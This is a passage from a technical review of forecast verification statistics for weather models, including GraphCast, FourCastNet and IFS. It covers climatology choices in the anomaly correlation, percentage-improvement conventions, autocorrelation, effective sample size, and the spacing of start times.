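Unlike the RMSE, the ACC depends on the climatology. Rasp and colleagues subtracted one mean per grid point, taken over all dates, and the original FourCastNet followed them. GraphCast's ACC uses a separate mean for each day of the year, computed from ERA5 for 1993 to 2016. WeatherBench 2 uses a separate mean for each combination of day and time of day.

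If the climatology is a single mean over all dates, the anomalies still contain the seasonal cycle. A mild January day in Chicago then counts as a large cold anomaly, and any forecast that gets the season right has one too, which raises the correlation. ECMWF gives misleadingly high correlations due to seasonal variation as the reason for subtracting a climate average.

A simple calculation shows the size of the effect. Let the variance of the weather around the normal for the date be 1, in both the forecast and the analysis, and let the two have a true correlation of 0.6. Let the seasonal cycle have a variance of 4. Assume that the forecast reproduces the cycle exactly, that the weather is uncorrelated with the cycle, and that the sums run over whole years. Relative to an all-date mean, each anomaly is the seasonal part plus the weather part. The covariance of the forecast and analysed anomalies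 is 4 + 0.6 = 4.6, and each has a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, so

ACC = 4.6 / √(5 × 5) = 0.92

More generally, a true correlation *r* becomes (*q* + *r*) / (*q* + 1), where *q* is the ratio of seasonal to weather variance. With *q* = 4, even a forecast whose weather is unrelated to the real weather scores 0.80.

The 0.92 figure applies to a pooled ACC. An average of single-forecast values is inflated less, because the seasonal part nearly vanishes in spring and autumn. If the seasonal part follows a cosine through the year, the single-forecast ACC ranges from 0.60 to 0.96 and averages 0.87.

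The 2020 WeatherBench results allow an estimate of the effect for real variables. Rasp and colleagues scored a forecast that was just the average for the calendar week, and so contained no information about the current weather. Its ACC would be close to zero against a climatology for each day, but was 0.65 for Z500, 0.77 for temperature at 850 hPa (about 1.5 km up) and 0.85 for temperature at two metres against the all-date mean. Under the assumptions above, the square of this ACC is the seasonal cycle's share of the total variance. The last column applies the formula to a forecast with a true correlation of 0.6.

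| Variable | ACC of the weekly climatology | Seasonal share of variance | ACC of a forecast with true correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z500 | 0.65 | 42% | 0.77 |
| Temperature at 850 hPa | 0.77 | 59% | 0.84 |
| Temperature at two metres | 0.85 | 72% | 0.89 |

The RMSEs in the same paper imply almost identical shares, which supports the estimate.

Passing the familiar threshold of 0.6 is little evidence on this scale that a forecast is useful, since the weekly climatology passes it for all three variables. A simple neural network that the paper included as a baseline had an ACC of 0.71 for Z500 five days ahead, but its RMSE was only about 7% lower than that of the weekly climatology (equivalent to 77 m, against 83 m).

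The FourCastNet team accounted for this difference when it compared its model with DLWP, a learned model from 2020 that had been scored with a daily climatology. The team recomputed FourCastNet's ACC with a daily climatology and reduced its forecasts to roughly DLWP's coarser grid. Without the change of climatology, part of FourCastNet's lead would have come from the seasonal cycle.

Within one paper, an all-date mean usually does less harm because it inflates both models' scores, but it also shrinks the gap between them. For example, with a seasonal variance of 4, true correlations of 0.6 and 0.7 become 0.92 and 0.94.

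Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, described the same problem for scores of yes-or-no events, such as whether the temperature exceeds a threshold. They imagined two islands where the temperature varies randomly around a fixed mean, α on one and −α on the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Each day's forecasts for an island are random draws from that island's climatology, so they have no skill. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days per island and scored the forecasts on whether the temperature would be above zero. When they pooled the islands, three standard scores all showed positive skill, and this apparent skill grew with α. For large α, nearly any forecast scored close to perfect.

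Hamill and Juras did not examine the ACC, but the same algebra applies. With α = 2 and a single mean for both islands, these worthless forecasts would have an ACC of 0.80, as in the seasonal example. Hamill and Juras recommend analysing each climate separately. For the ACC, subtracting the normal for each place and date serves much the same purpose.

### Smoothing, time of day and warming

A daily climatology for 6 March that averages 24 values, one from each year of GraphCast's base period, contains some chance variation from those particular years. The evaluator subtracts this average from both the forecast and the analysis, so both anomalies contain the same error. If the years are independent and the test year lies outside the base period, this raises the measured correlation to about 0.62 when the true correlation is 0.60.

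Rasp and colleagues reduce this noise in WeatherBench 2 by averaging over a 61-day window around each date, with weights that fall linearly to zero at its edges. This slightly flattens the seasonal cycle. They also compute a separate mean for each time of day, which removes the normal contrast between day and night from the anomalies. This matters most for temperature near the ground. A climatology with one value per calendar day leaves that contrast in both the forecast and verification anomalies.

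Warming can also raise the ACC, because a recent forecast and its analysis are both likely to be warmer than the climatology. The WeatherBench 2 climatology covers 1990 to 2019, so its midpoint is about fifteen years before the 2020 test year. Rasp and colleagues acknowledge that the period includes some climate drift, especially in temperature, but do not correct for it. WeatherBench 2 uses the uncentred ACC, which would rise from 0.60 to 0.63 if the shared offset were 0.3 standard deviations of the weather. The centred form removes a uniform offset, but not the pattern of faster warming over land and the Arctic.

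A later base period reduces the offset, but if it includes the test year, the climatology will contain some of the weather it should be independent of. When two models share a base period, the remaining effect on their ranking should be small. It matters more in comparisons of ACC values from different decades or papers.

Weather centres dealt with this by agreeing on a common climatology. In a presentation on verifying global forecasts, ECMWF (2011) reported that the WMO's revised standard, approved that June, based the common climatology on ERA-Interim, the reanalysis that preceded ERA5. The presentation compared three models' scores for 850 hPa temperature under a climatology from the 1980s and under the new one. The WMO's verification group also reviewed the Japan Meteorological Agency's tests of how a new climatology changes the ACC (WMO, 2012).

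### Expressing a difference as a percentage

Papers often publish a relative difference instead of the scores themselves. Like a skill score, it divides the difference between a model and a reference by the largest improvement possible. A perfect RMSE is 0 and a perfect ACC is 1, so for model A and reference B the two normalisations are

(RMSE<sub>A</sub> − RMSE<sub>B</sub>) / RMSE<sub>B</sub>  and  (ACC<sub>A</sub> − ACC<sub>B</sub>) / (1 − ACC<sub>B</sub>)

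GraphCast's evaluation uses both in this form, so an improvement is negative for the RMSE and positive for the ACC. Choi and Hong reverse the sign for the RMSE, so an improvement is also positive.

The denominator of the ACC formula becomes very small when the reference is already good. The next table shows the same gain of 0.002 at three levels. The last column gives the equivalent fall in RMSE if both models are as active as the analysis.

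| Reference ACC | New ACC | Normalised ACC gain | Fall in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.600 | 0.602 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 0.900 | 0.902 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.990 | 0.992 | 20% | 11% |

The 20% in the last row is a real relative improvement, because 1 − ACC is proportional to the squared error when activity is equal. A normalised ACC gain is therefore roughly twice the percentage fall in RMSE, so the two are not directly comparable. The absolute change can still be small. With an activity of 100 m, the RMSE in the last row falls from 14.1 m to 12.6 m.

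When the ACC is close to 1, the percentage of the remaining gap that a gain closes is also sensitive to rounding. The 2020 WeatherBench paper lists the ACC of ECMWF's three-day Z500 forecasts as 0.99, which could be rounded from any value between 0.985 and 0.995. A gain of 0.002 over that forecast could therefore close anywhere from 13% to 40% of the gap.

Under the assumptions of the seasonal example, using an all-date mean does not change the normalised gain, because it shrinks the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The step from 0.6 to 0.7 becomes a step from 0.92 to 0.94, and both are normalised gains of 25%. A skill score relative to climatology does depend on which climatology is used. The simple neural network above has an RMSE 30% lower than that of the all-date mean, but only 7% lower than that of the weekly climatology.

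The percentage improvement also depends on whether errors are averaged before or after taking the ratio. Suppose a new model halves the summer error in the first example from 20 m to 10 m and leaves the winter error at 65 m. The averaged RMSE falls by 12% and the pooled RMSE by 3%, but averaging the percentage reductions for each forecast gives 25%. Choi and Hong take ratios only after averaging over all start times, and GraphCast's skill scores are also ratios of averages.

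A headline percentage is often also averaged over variables and lead times. The RMSE of Astra's ensemble mean was 6.1% lower than that of ECMWF's ensemble, averaged over four variables and the first ten days. For a wider set of twelve variables, the median improvement was 10.3% on day three, 6.0% on day five and 2.1% on day ten. Averaging the same forecasts over a different range of lead times would have given a noticeably different headline figure.

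### What must match before comparing two papers

The conventions of four well-known evaluations differ in almost every respect.

| | WeatherBench (2020) | Original FourCastNet | GraphCast | WeatherBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | Averaged | Averaged | Averaged, except for filtered forecasts | Pooled |
| ACC | Pooled | Averaged | Averaged | Averaged |
| Climatology | All dates | All dates | Day of year | Day of year and time of day |
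| Scoring grid | 5.625° | 0.25° | 0.25° | 1.5° |
| Test period | 2017–2018 | 2018 | 2018 | 2020 |

Two RMSEs are comparable only if they refer to the same variable, level, region and lead time, and if both are averaged or both pooled. They should also use the same test period, start times and analysis as truth. Units may need converting too. For example, the 2020 WeatherBench paper gives Z500 as geopotential in m²/s², which has to be divided by 9.81 to give a height in metres.

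Scores can depend on the grid used to compute them. In 2020, Rasp and colleagues found differences of less than 1% when they scored some of their baselines on finer grids. In WeatherBench 2, Rasp and colleagues warn that absolute scores can differ significantly between resolutions, although the relative differences between models stay consistent. WeatherBench 2 also gives little or no weight to points that usually lie below ground, such as the 850 hPa level under high mountains, where the archived values are only interpolated. Including those points gives the same forecast a somewhat different score.

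ACC scores must also use the same climatology, including its base period and smoothing, and the same form, centred or uncentred. Percentages must also use the same reference forecast, sign convention and order of averaging and division.

Readers can correct some mismatches using published figures. If a paper gives both the average and the standard deviation of the single-forecast RMSEs, the formula for *s* converts the averaged RMSE into a pooled one. Changing the climatology requires the forecast fields, or at least their anomalies. Scoring both models' forecasts with the same code is safest, and WeatherBench 2 provides open evaluation code and reference data for this.

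## Estimating how many independent forecasts a test set holds

A year of twice-daily forecasts gives 730 scores for each variable and lead time, but the scores are autocorrelated, so they give less certainty than 730 independent scores would. An evaluator can use the autocorrelation to calculate how many independent forecasts would give the same certainty. For five-day forecasts of Z500, that number is about 100 for one model's average score, but nearly 500 for the difference between two versions of the same model.

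### The variance of an average of related scores

Let *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>n</sub> be the scores of *n* forecasts from equally spaced start times, such as their RMSEs for Z500 on day five. We assume the series is stationary, meaning its mean, variance σ² and autocorrelations stay the same throughout. Let *r*<sub>j</sub> be the autocorrelation at lag *j*, which is the correlation between scores *j* start times apart.

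The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of all pairs, including each score paired with itself. The *n* self-pairs contribute σ² each. There are *n* − *j* pairs of scores at lag *j*. Each has a covariance of σ²*r*<sub>j</sub> and counts twice, once in each order. Dividing the sum by *n* to get the average divides the variance by *n*², so

Var(average) = (σ² / *n*²) × [ *n* + 2 Σ (*n* − *j*) *r*<sub>j</sub> ] = (σ² / *n*) × [ 1 + 2 Σ (1 − *j*/*n*) *r*<sub>j</sub> ]

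where the sum runs over all lags from 1 to *n* − 1. The factor σ²/*n* is the variance of an average of independent scores. The second bracket, which will be called *V* below, is the correction for autocorrelation. Its square root is the inflation factor *k*, by which the standard error grows.

For three scores with *r*<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 and *r*<sub>2</sub> = 0.25, *V* = 1 + 2 × (⅔ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 0.25) = 1.83 and *k* = 1.35, so the standard error is 35% larger than for three independent scores.

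### Effective sample size and decorrelation time

The effective sample size is the number of independent scores whose average would have the same variance:

*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* / *V* = *n* / *k*²

In the example it is 3 / 1.83 = 1.6. Jarman and Smith (2018) recount in *Quantifying the predictability of a predictand* that atmospheric scientists have worked on this problem since at least the 1970s. The formula can also be used outside weather forecasting. *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence* (2025) applies it, with the same weights, to averages from computer simulations of fluid flow.

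In a long series the autocorrelation fades at lags much shorter than *n*, so the weights 1 − *j*/*n* are close to 1 wherever they matter. Multiplying *V* by the interval Δ*t* between start times then gives the integral decorrelation time,

*T* = Δ*t* × (1 + 2 Σ *r*<sub>j</sub>)

The effective sample size is the length of the test period divided by *T*. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, uses *T*, counted in samples, to judge computer-generated random sequences. If *T* is 20, about 20 samples contain as much information as one independent sample.

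Many papers instead quote the e-folding time, the time the autocorrelation takes to fall to 1/e, or about 0.37. If the autocorrelation decays exponentially and the start times are close together, *T* is about twice the e-folding time, so dividing the test period by the e-folding time would give about twice the actual number of independent forecasts.

The e-folding time can be more seriously misleading when the autocorrelation drops quickly at first but then stays above zero for many lags. Suppose it is 0.3 at the first lag and 0.1 at each of the next ten. The e-folding time is less than one step, as it would be for nearly independent scores, but *V* is 1 + 2 × (0.3 + 1.0) = 3.6, so the number of independent scores is little more than a quarter of the series length.

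A paper that reports a decorrelation time should therefore also give its definition and the spacing of the start times. The spacing matters because *T* cannot be shorter than Δ*t* unless some autocorrelations are negative.

### First- and second-order autoregressive models

An evaluator has to estimate the true autocorrelations from the scores. Putting the usual estimates for every lag into the formula makes *V* zero for any series. This happens because the deviations of the scores from their average add up to zero, and so do the products of all pairs of deviations, including each deviation paired with itself. Evaluators avoid this by estimating only the first one or two autocorrelations and calculating the rest from a simple statistical model.

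The first-order autoregressive model, AR(1), assumes that each score's deviation from the mean is a fixed fraction of the previous deviation plus a new random term. If the fraction is *r*, the autocorrelation is *r* at lag 1, *r*² at lag 2, *r*³ at lag 3 and so on. These terms form a geometric series, which adds up to *r* / (1 − *r*). For a long series, *V* is therefore (1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*), and

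*n*<sub>eff</sub> = *n* (1 − *r*) / (1 + *r*)

This shortcut leaves out the weights, which matter in a very short series. For ten forecasts with *r* = 0.76, it gives 1.4 effective forecasts, while the full formula gives 2.1. For 730 forecasts, the two results differ by less than 1%.

Studies of learned models often estimate the effective sample size from the lag-1 autocorrelation alone. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) used hindsight to search for the initial conditions from which GraphCast would have made its best forecasts. Their longest forecasts had 61 start times, six days apart. The errors at a lead time of 35 days had a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.08, which reduced the effective sample size to 61 × 0.92 / 1.08 = 52. This correction is cautious but imprecise, because an autocorrelation estimated from 61 independent values has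 a standard error of about 0.13. For lead times up to 15 days, they found autocorrelations below 0.01 and treated the forecasts as independent.

Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*, applied the same formula to differences between two models' scores and limited the result to between 2 and *n*. The upper limit matters when the estimated autocorrelation is negative, because the formula would then give more independent forecasts than the test contains.

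AR(1) leaves no freedom in how the autocorrelation fades, since the value at lag 2 must be the square of the value at lag 1. Real scores can fade more slowly than that. In a twice-daily series, forecasts 24 hours apart also share a time of day, while those 12 hours apart do not. The second-order model, AR(2), therefore makes each deviation depend on the previous two, with coefficients φ<sub>1</sub> and φ<sub>2</sub>. The first two autocorrelations determine both:

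φ<sub>1</sub> = *r*<sub>1</sub> (1 − *r*<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>²)

φ<sub>2</sub> = (*r*<sub>2</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>²) / (1 − *r*<sub>1</sub>²)

*V* = (1 − φ<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> − φ<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub>) / (1 − φ<sub>1</sub> − φ<sub>2</sub>)²

The numerator of *V* is the share of the variance that comes from the new random term at each step. The denominator accounts for persistence. A random term of size 1 affects the current score and, more weakly, all later ones. These effects add up to 1 / (1 − φ<sub>1</sub> − φ<sub>2</sub>). If *r*<sub>2</sub> equals *r*<sub>1</sub>², φ<sub>2</sub> is zero and the formula reduces to the AR(1) result.

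### The weather, the scores and the differences

A decorrelation time describes a particular series. Forecast evaluation has three candidates: the weather variable itself, the scores of one model, and the paired differences between two models' scores. Evaluators publish averages of only the last two, so a decorrelation time estimated from the weather variable may not apply to those averages.

Vonich and Hakim measured the autocorrelation of ERA5 anomalies at each grid point for 2020, at lags from half a day to five days, and compared it with the autocorrelation of their corrections to GraphCast's initial conditions. The corrections to Z500, 850 hPa temperature and 500 hPa west–east wind had e-folding times of 1.0 to 1.5 days. The autocorrelation of the anomalies decayed markedly more slowly, so at a typical point these variables have e-folding times of more than a day or so.

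That figure does not apply to forecast scores, which summarise errors over a hemisphere or the globe. Those errors depend on how predictable the weather is as well as on the weather itself. Jarman and Smith showed with simple mathematical systems that autocorrelation in the predicted variable is neither necessary nor sufficient for autocorrelation in the scores.

One of their systems was an AR(1) process, whose values are correlated in time even though the forecast scores need not be. For example, a one-step forecast from a perfect model misses only the new random term, which is unrelated to the one before. For the logistic map, a one-line equation that produces chaotic values, the forecast scores were correlated from one step to the next even though the values had no linear correlation. In a third system, Lorenz's three-equation model of convection, both the variable and the scores were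 correlated in time, with lag-1 autocorrelations of about 0.96 and 0.45 in one example.

The Lorenz example also shows how to measure *V* without an autoregressive model. Jarman and Smith divided 128 consecutive scores into eight blocks of 16 and averaged each block. The variance of the eight averages was 0.15. When they first shuffled the scores at random, which destroys the autocorrelation, the variance was 0.05. The ratio gives a *V* of about 3, compared with 2.4 from AR(1) with the weights included. The two values agree reasonably well, given that eight averages are too few for a precise ratio. The method needs a long record because each block yields only one average.

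### Two and a half years of ECMWF test forecasts

The most detailed measurements for real forecasts come from Alan Geer's study for ECMWF, *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, which appeared as a memorandum in 2015 and in a journal in 2016. Geer wanted to know why later tests so often failed to reproduce the results of earlier tests of changes to IFS. Answering this required far more forecasts than a routine test provides.

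Geer ran the 2013 version of IFS twice a day from 1 January 2011 to 31 July 2013, on a grid of about 40 km, which gave 1,885 forecasts. There were three such runs:

- The control used the standard system with all observations.
- The second run left out one satellite instrument, a microwave sounder that measures temperature in deep layers of the atmosphere. Six others of the same type remained.
- The third run, called the noise run, had the same science and the same observations as the control. A technical change altered the order of some additions in the computer, and with it the rounding errors. These tiny differences grew as the analyses and forecasts proceeded.

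Each run produced its own analyses and forecasts, and Geer scored the forecasts against that run's analyses. The noise run shows how much two equally good systems can differ by chance, which allowed Geer to check significance tests on a case with no real difference.

The main score was the RMSE of the 500 hPa height between 20°N and the North Pole. For the control's five-day forecasts, it reached 65 m in winter and sometimes fell to 20 m in summer. Spells of large or small errors lasted a week or more. The autocorrelation of these scores was 0.76 for start times 12 hours apart and 0.60 for those 24 hours apart.

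The scores of the run without the satellite instrument rose and fell almost exactly as the control's did, because both runs forecast the same weather with nearly the same model. Subtracting the control's score from the other run's score at each start time removed most of this shared variation. The autocorrelation of the differences was only 0.15 at a lag of 12 hours and 0.07 at 24 hours, and practically zero at longer lags.

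### What 730 forecasts are worth

These autocorrelations give the following results for a year of twice-daily five-day forecasts.

| Series | Statistical model | *k* | Effective forecasts out of 730 | Integral decorrelation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model's scores | AR(1) | 2.71 | 100 | 3.7 days |
| One model's scores | AR(2) | 2.86 | 90 | 4.1 days |
| Paired differences | AR(1) | 1.16 | 540 | 16 hours |
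| Paired differences | AR(2) | 1.22 | 490 | 18 hours |

For the paired differences, the AR(2) coefficients are φ<sub>1</sub> = 0.143 and φ<sub>2</sub> = 0.049, which give *V* = 0.975 / 0.808² = 1.49 and *k* = 1.22. AR(1) understates the correction because it predicts a 24-hour autocorrelation of 0.15² = 0.02, while the observed value is 0.07.

Readers who consult the memorandum will find a value of 1.13 under AR(1), not 1.16. Geer obtained it by setting *r*<sub>2</sub> to zero in the AR(2) formulas, but in an AR(1) process *r*<sub>2</sub> equals *r*<sub>1</sub>². The standard formula gives √(1.15 / 0.85) = 1.16. (The same table also prints the 12-hour autocorrelation as 1.15, a misprint for 0.15.)

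Pairing lets a test estimate the difference between two models far more precisely than either model's own average score, because the differences are less autocorrelated and much less variable than the scores. In Geer's comparison with the satellite run, the differences had a standard deviation of 1.77 m. With 490 effective forecasts, the standard error of the average difference is 1.77 / √490 = 0.08 m. If the scores of a single run had a standard deviation of 10 m, which is plausible for scores between 20 and 65 m, the standard error of their annual average with 100 effective forecasts would be 10 / √100 = 1 m.

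### Decorrelation times for two different models

Geer compared versions of one physical system. A learned model and a physical one have less in common, so their differences may depend more on the weather and last longer. The GraphCast evaluation provides a test of this, because Lam and colleagues applied Geer's AR(2) method to the paired differences in RMSE between GraphCast and HRES for 2018. They used 730 start times for short lead times and 729 for long ones.

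Across all variables, levels and lead times, *k* ranged from 1.21 to 6.75, so the effective number of forecasts ranged from 501 down to 16. The table gives the effective sample sizes for selected variables. The decorrelation times in brackets are the length of the year divided by these numbers.

| Variable | 12 hours ahead | 2 days ahead | 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z500 | 319 (1.1 days) | 337 (1.1 days) | 268 (1.4 days) |
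| West–east wind at 10 m | 143 (2.6 days) | 370 (1.0 days) | 239 (1.5 days) |
| South–north wind at 10 m | 298 (1.2 days) | 365 (1.0 days) | 283 (1.3 days) |
| Temperature at 2 m | 39 (9 days) | 108 (3.4 days) | 249 (1.5 days) |
| West–east wind at 50 hPa | 21 (17 days) | 21 (17 days) | 55 (7 days) |

A year of twice-daily forecasts holds roughly 150 to 370 independent comparisons for Z500 and the wind at 10 m. The decorrelation time for Z500 is between 1.1 and 1.4 days, compared with 18 hours in Geer's data. The lead times differ, but the longer decorrelation time is consistent with the expectation that differences between dissimilar models persist longer.

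Part of the autocorrelation at long lead times comes from how the models were compared. From day four onwards, HRES forecasts were available only for 00 and 12 UTC starts, while GraphCast started at 06 and 18 UTC. Lam and colleagues therefore compared each GraphCast score with the average of the HRES scores from six hours earlier and six hours later. Consecutive differences between the GraphCast score and the HRES average share one HRES forecast, which makes them more alike.

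The very long decorrelation times occur at short lead times and high in the atmosphere. Geer also found much higher autocorrelation in the stratosphere, where systematic errors dominate the scores. Systematic errors probably explain the long decorrelation times for near-surface temperature too. Twelve hours ahead, chaotic errors have had little time to grow, so much of the difference between two models comes from their biases, which change slowly with the season and the weather pattern.

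The number of effective forecasts in a test set depends on what is being forecast. The same 730 start times are equivalent to 337 independent comparisons for Z500 two days ahead and 21 for wind at 50 hPa. Applying one value of *k* to every variable will overstate the certainty of some results and understate that of others.

Rowell and Kupssinskü (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of GraphCast for Medium-Range Weather Forecasting over Brazil*, compared GraphCast with HRES over four regions of Brazil in March, July and October 2024 and January 2025. They treated the months as independent blocks, because a lag-1 autocorrelation across the whole series would have paired the last forecast of March with the first of July. Their AR(2) correction reduced the 244 forecasts to the equivalent of between 90 and 215 independent ones. Their factor *k* is the variance factor *V*, so their values of 1.13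 to 2.72 correspond to inflation factors of 1.06 to 1.65.

### Errors in the estimated inflation factor

The inflation factor *k* is also uncertain, because it depends on autocorrelations estimated from a limited sample. Geer measured this uncertainty using artificial random series with the same autocorrelation as the paired differences, and therefore a true *k* of 1.22. For each of four sample sizes, Geer generated 1,000 series and estimated *k* from each with the AR(2) formula.

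| Forecasts in the sample | Mean estimate of *k* | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 2.14 |
| 60 | 1.16 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 1.98 |
| 360 | 1.21 | 0.09 | 0.96 | 1.59 |
| 1,885 | 1.22 | 0.04 | 1.11 | 1.35 |

Small samples give estimates of *k* that are too low on average. With ten forecasts, the mean estimate is below 1, which would make the error bars shorter than those for independent forecasts. In the most extreme case, a *k* of 0.22 would give ten forecasts an effective sample size of more than 200. One of ECMWF's verification programs prevents this by setting a minimum *k* of 1.

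Geer suggested that the first and last forecasts in a short sample may contribute less to the autocorrelation. A short sample can also lead to an underestimate because the evaluator measures deviations from the sample average, not from the true mean. If a spell of difficult weather fills most of a short test, it raises the average error, and the errors in that spell no longer look unusual. The estimated autocorrelation therefore misses the persistence that makes the average unreliable.

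With 60 forecasts, the bias is modest but the scatter is large. Two teams that each tested the same change for a month could easily obtain *k* values of 0.95 and 1.4, which would make one team's error bars almost 50% longer than the other's. Even with 360 forecasts, about half a year, *k* typically varies between 1.12 and 1.30, so the estimated effective sample size could be anywhere from about 210 to 290.

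Geer therefore recommended using a fixed value of *k*, estimated from a very large sample, instead of estimating it again for each test. For medium-range scores outside the tropics, the recommended values are 1.22 for forecasts every 12 hours and 1.07 for forecasts every 24 hours. A fixed value is sensible for a weather centre that tests many small changes to one system, but less suitable for comparing a learned model with a physical one, where *k* can be larger. In the GraphCast comparison, *k* was 1.47 for two-day Z500 forecasts and 4.3 for 12-hour forecasts of temperature at two metres.

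An evaluator without a large archive of similar comparisons has to estimate *k* from the test itself, and this estimate is least reliable when the correction is largest. If the differences take 17 days to decorrelate, a year contains only about 21 independent episodes from which to estimate the autocorrelation and any other statistic.

### Seasonal cycles

All these formulas assume a stationary series, but a single model's scores vary with the season, so two scores from the same season resemble each other even if they are weeks apart. The autocorrelation of 0.76 includes this seasonal effect.

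As a rough example, suppose the seasonal cycle accounts for 30% of the variance of the scores. It barely changes in 12 hours, so the observed autocorrelation is 0.3 + 0.7 × *r*<sub>w</sub>, where *r*<sub>w</sub> is the autocorrelation of the remaining, weather-related part. An observed autocorrelation of 0.76 then implies that *r*<sub>w</sub> is 0.66, which gives a *V* of 4.8 under AR(1).

The regular seasonal cycle adds no uncertainty to an average over a complete year, because every year contains each season once. Only the weather-related 70% of the variance counts, which reduces the overall factor from 7.3 for the raw scores to 0.7 × 4.8 = 3.4. The year would then be equivalent to about 215 independent forecasts, so the simple estimate of 100 is probably too cautious for a full-year average.

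For a test that covers only part of a year, the error is in the opposite direction. The average of a winter test is at best a good estimate of winter skill, and correcting for autocorrelation does not make it an estimate for the whole year.

Seasonal variation affects paired differences less, because subtraction removes the part of the seasonal cycle that both models share. Lam and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the separate scores of GraphCast and HRES, but described them as approximate and did not use them to decide whether a difference was significant. Some seasonal variation can remain in the differences, for instance if one model is better in winter and the other in summer. Plotting the differences against the date is a simple way to check for it.

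### Variation between years

A single test year also provides no information about variation from one year to the next, however many start times are used. The autocorrelation formulas rely on persistence over days or weeks, so they estimate only how much the average would change if the same kind of year happened again with different weather.

Papers on learned models often aim at a more general conclusion. *GenCast* (2023), which introduces a learned ensemble model, uses significance tests to draw conclusions about the scores that infinitely many years of evaluation would give, assuming a stationary climate. These conclusions hold if other years would favour the same model to the same degree, but the test data come only from 2019 and cannot show this.

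Let σ<sub>y</sub> be the standard deviation of the true yearly averages. With *m* test years and *n* forecasts in total, the variance of the overall average is approximately

σ² *V* / *n* + σ<sub>y</sub>² / *m*

Adding start times within the same year reduces only the first term. For the paired differences above, the standard error from one year was 0.08 m. If the true difference between the two models also varied by 0.1 m from year to year, the full standard error would be √(0.08² + 0.1²) = 0.13 m.

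Such variation can be large for a single model. For instance, a test confined to 2010 would have fallen entirely within the two years of high activity that raised ECMWF's ACC. It is harder to establish how much the differences between models vary from year to year, because the published results for many learned models cover only one or two test years.

Over southern Brazil, GraphCast's five-day Z500 error was 52% larger than that of HRES in July 2024, but smaller in each of the other three months tested. Rowell and Kupssinskü attribute the July result to difficulty with the fast-moving weather systems of the southern winter. They may be right, but all of the roughly 60 July forecasts come from the same winter. These forecasts are good evidence that GraphCast did worse in July 2024, but forecasts from several winters would be needed to show that it does worse in winter generally.

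## Choosing the number and spacing of initial conditions

An evaluation usually has one or two test years and limited computing time, so the team has to decide how many forecasts to run and how far apart to start them. Forecasts that start close together have correlated scores. Spacing them widely enough to remove the correlation, as several evaluations of learned models have done, simplifies the statistics. But it usually makes the result less certain, because the forecasts left out would have added some information.

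### FourCastNet's start times

In *FourCastNet*, Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022) compared an early learned model with IFS for 2018. They started the model from ERA5 and matched each forecast with an archived IFS forecast from the same start time. They spaced the start times using a "rough estimate" of each variable's decorrelation time.

| Variable | Forecasts | Days between start times |
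|---|---|---|
| Z500 | 36 | 9 |
| Temperature at 850 hPa | 36 | 9 |
| Temperature at 2 m | 40 | 9 |
| Wind at 10 m | 178 | 2 |
| Precipitation | 180 | 2 |

Some figures in the paper's appendix average over 32 forecasts, started nine days apart, for every variable, including wind. The ACC of the 10 m wind is therefore averaged over 178 forecasts in one figure and 32 in another.

These decorrelation times are for the weather variables, not for the scores or paired differences that an evaluation averages. For Z500, nine days is more than twice the decorrelation time of one model's five-day scores and more than six times that of the differences between GraphCast and HRES. The two-day spacing for wind is closer to what is needed, since the two models' differences in 10 m wind decorrelated in 1.0 to 2.6 days.

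### Quartile bands and confidence intervals

The shaded bands around FourCastNet's curves contain the middle half of the single-forecast scores, from the first to the third quartile. Pathak and colleagues correctly present the bands as a measure of how much the scores vary between start times. Readers can easily mistake them for confidence intervals, which show how uncertain the average is.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the quartiles lie 0.67 standard deviations above and below the mean, however many forecasts there are. A 95% confidence interval for the mean of 36 independent scores extends 1.96 / √36 = 0.33 standard deviations each way, about half as far as the quartiles. With 178 independent scores, it would extend 0.15 standard deviations.

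Quartile bands are even less informative about the difference between two models. If the five-day scores of both models have a standard deviation of 10 m, as in the earlier example, each band extends 6.7 m either side of its curve, and the bands of two similar models overlap almost completely. But with a year of twice-daily forecasts and paired differences like those in Alan Geer's ECMWF study, an average difference of 0.16 m would be statistically significant.

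### Thinning a fixed test year

If a team keeps every eighteenth forecast from a twice-daily series, the scores are nine days apart and close to independent. The team can then divide the standard deviation by √*n* to get the standard error, with no correction for autocorrelation. However, this discards seventeen forecasts for every one kept, and each of those carried some new information, though less than an independent forecast would.

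The next table gives the estimated loss for a one-year test period, based on autocorrelations from *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, Geer's study of five-day Z500 forecasts north of the tropics. For one model's scores, the autocorrelation is 0.76 at 12 hours and, under the AR(1) model, falls to 0.58 at one day, 0.33 at two days and 0.01 at nine days. Paired differences are practically independent when they are two or more days apart.

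| Spacing | Forecasts in a year | Effective forecasts, one model's score | Effective forecasts, paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 730 | 100 | 490 |
| 1 day | 365 | 98 | 320 |
| 2 days | 183 | 91 | 180 |
| 3 days | 122 | 82 | 120 |
| 9 days | 41 | 40 | 40 |

Starting one forecast every two days is almost as good as starting two a day for measuring a single model's average score. But it gives less than 40% as many effective forecasts for measuring the difference between two models.

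FourCastNet's 36 Z500 forecasts are equivalent to 36 independent ones. Twice-daily starts in the same year are equivalent to 100 independent forecasts when scoring one model and 490 when measuring the paired difference between two models. Using only the 36 forecasts therefore widens the error bars by a factor of √(100/36) = 1.7 for one model's score and √(490/36) = 3.7 for a paired difference.

The factor of 3.7 applies to two versions of one physical model. For GraphCast and HRES, a year of twice-daily Z500 forecasts was equivalent to between 268 and 337 independent comparisons, so thinning to 36 would widen the error bars about threefold. The calculation of the 1.7 factor counts the seasonal cycle as random variation. If a regular seasonal cycle accounts for 30% of the variance and both sets of start times cover the whole year evenly, the factor rises to about 2.

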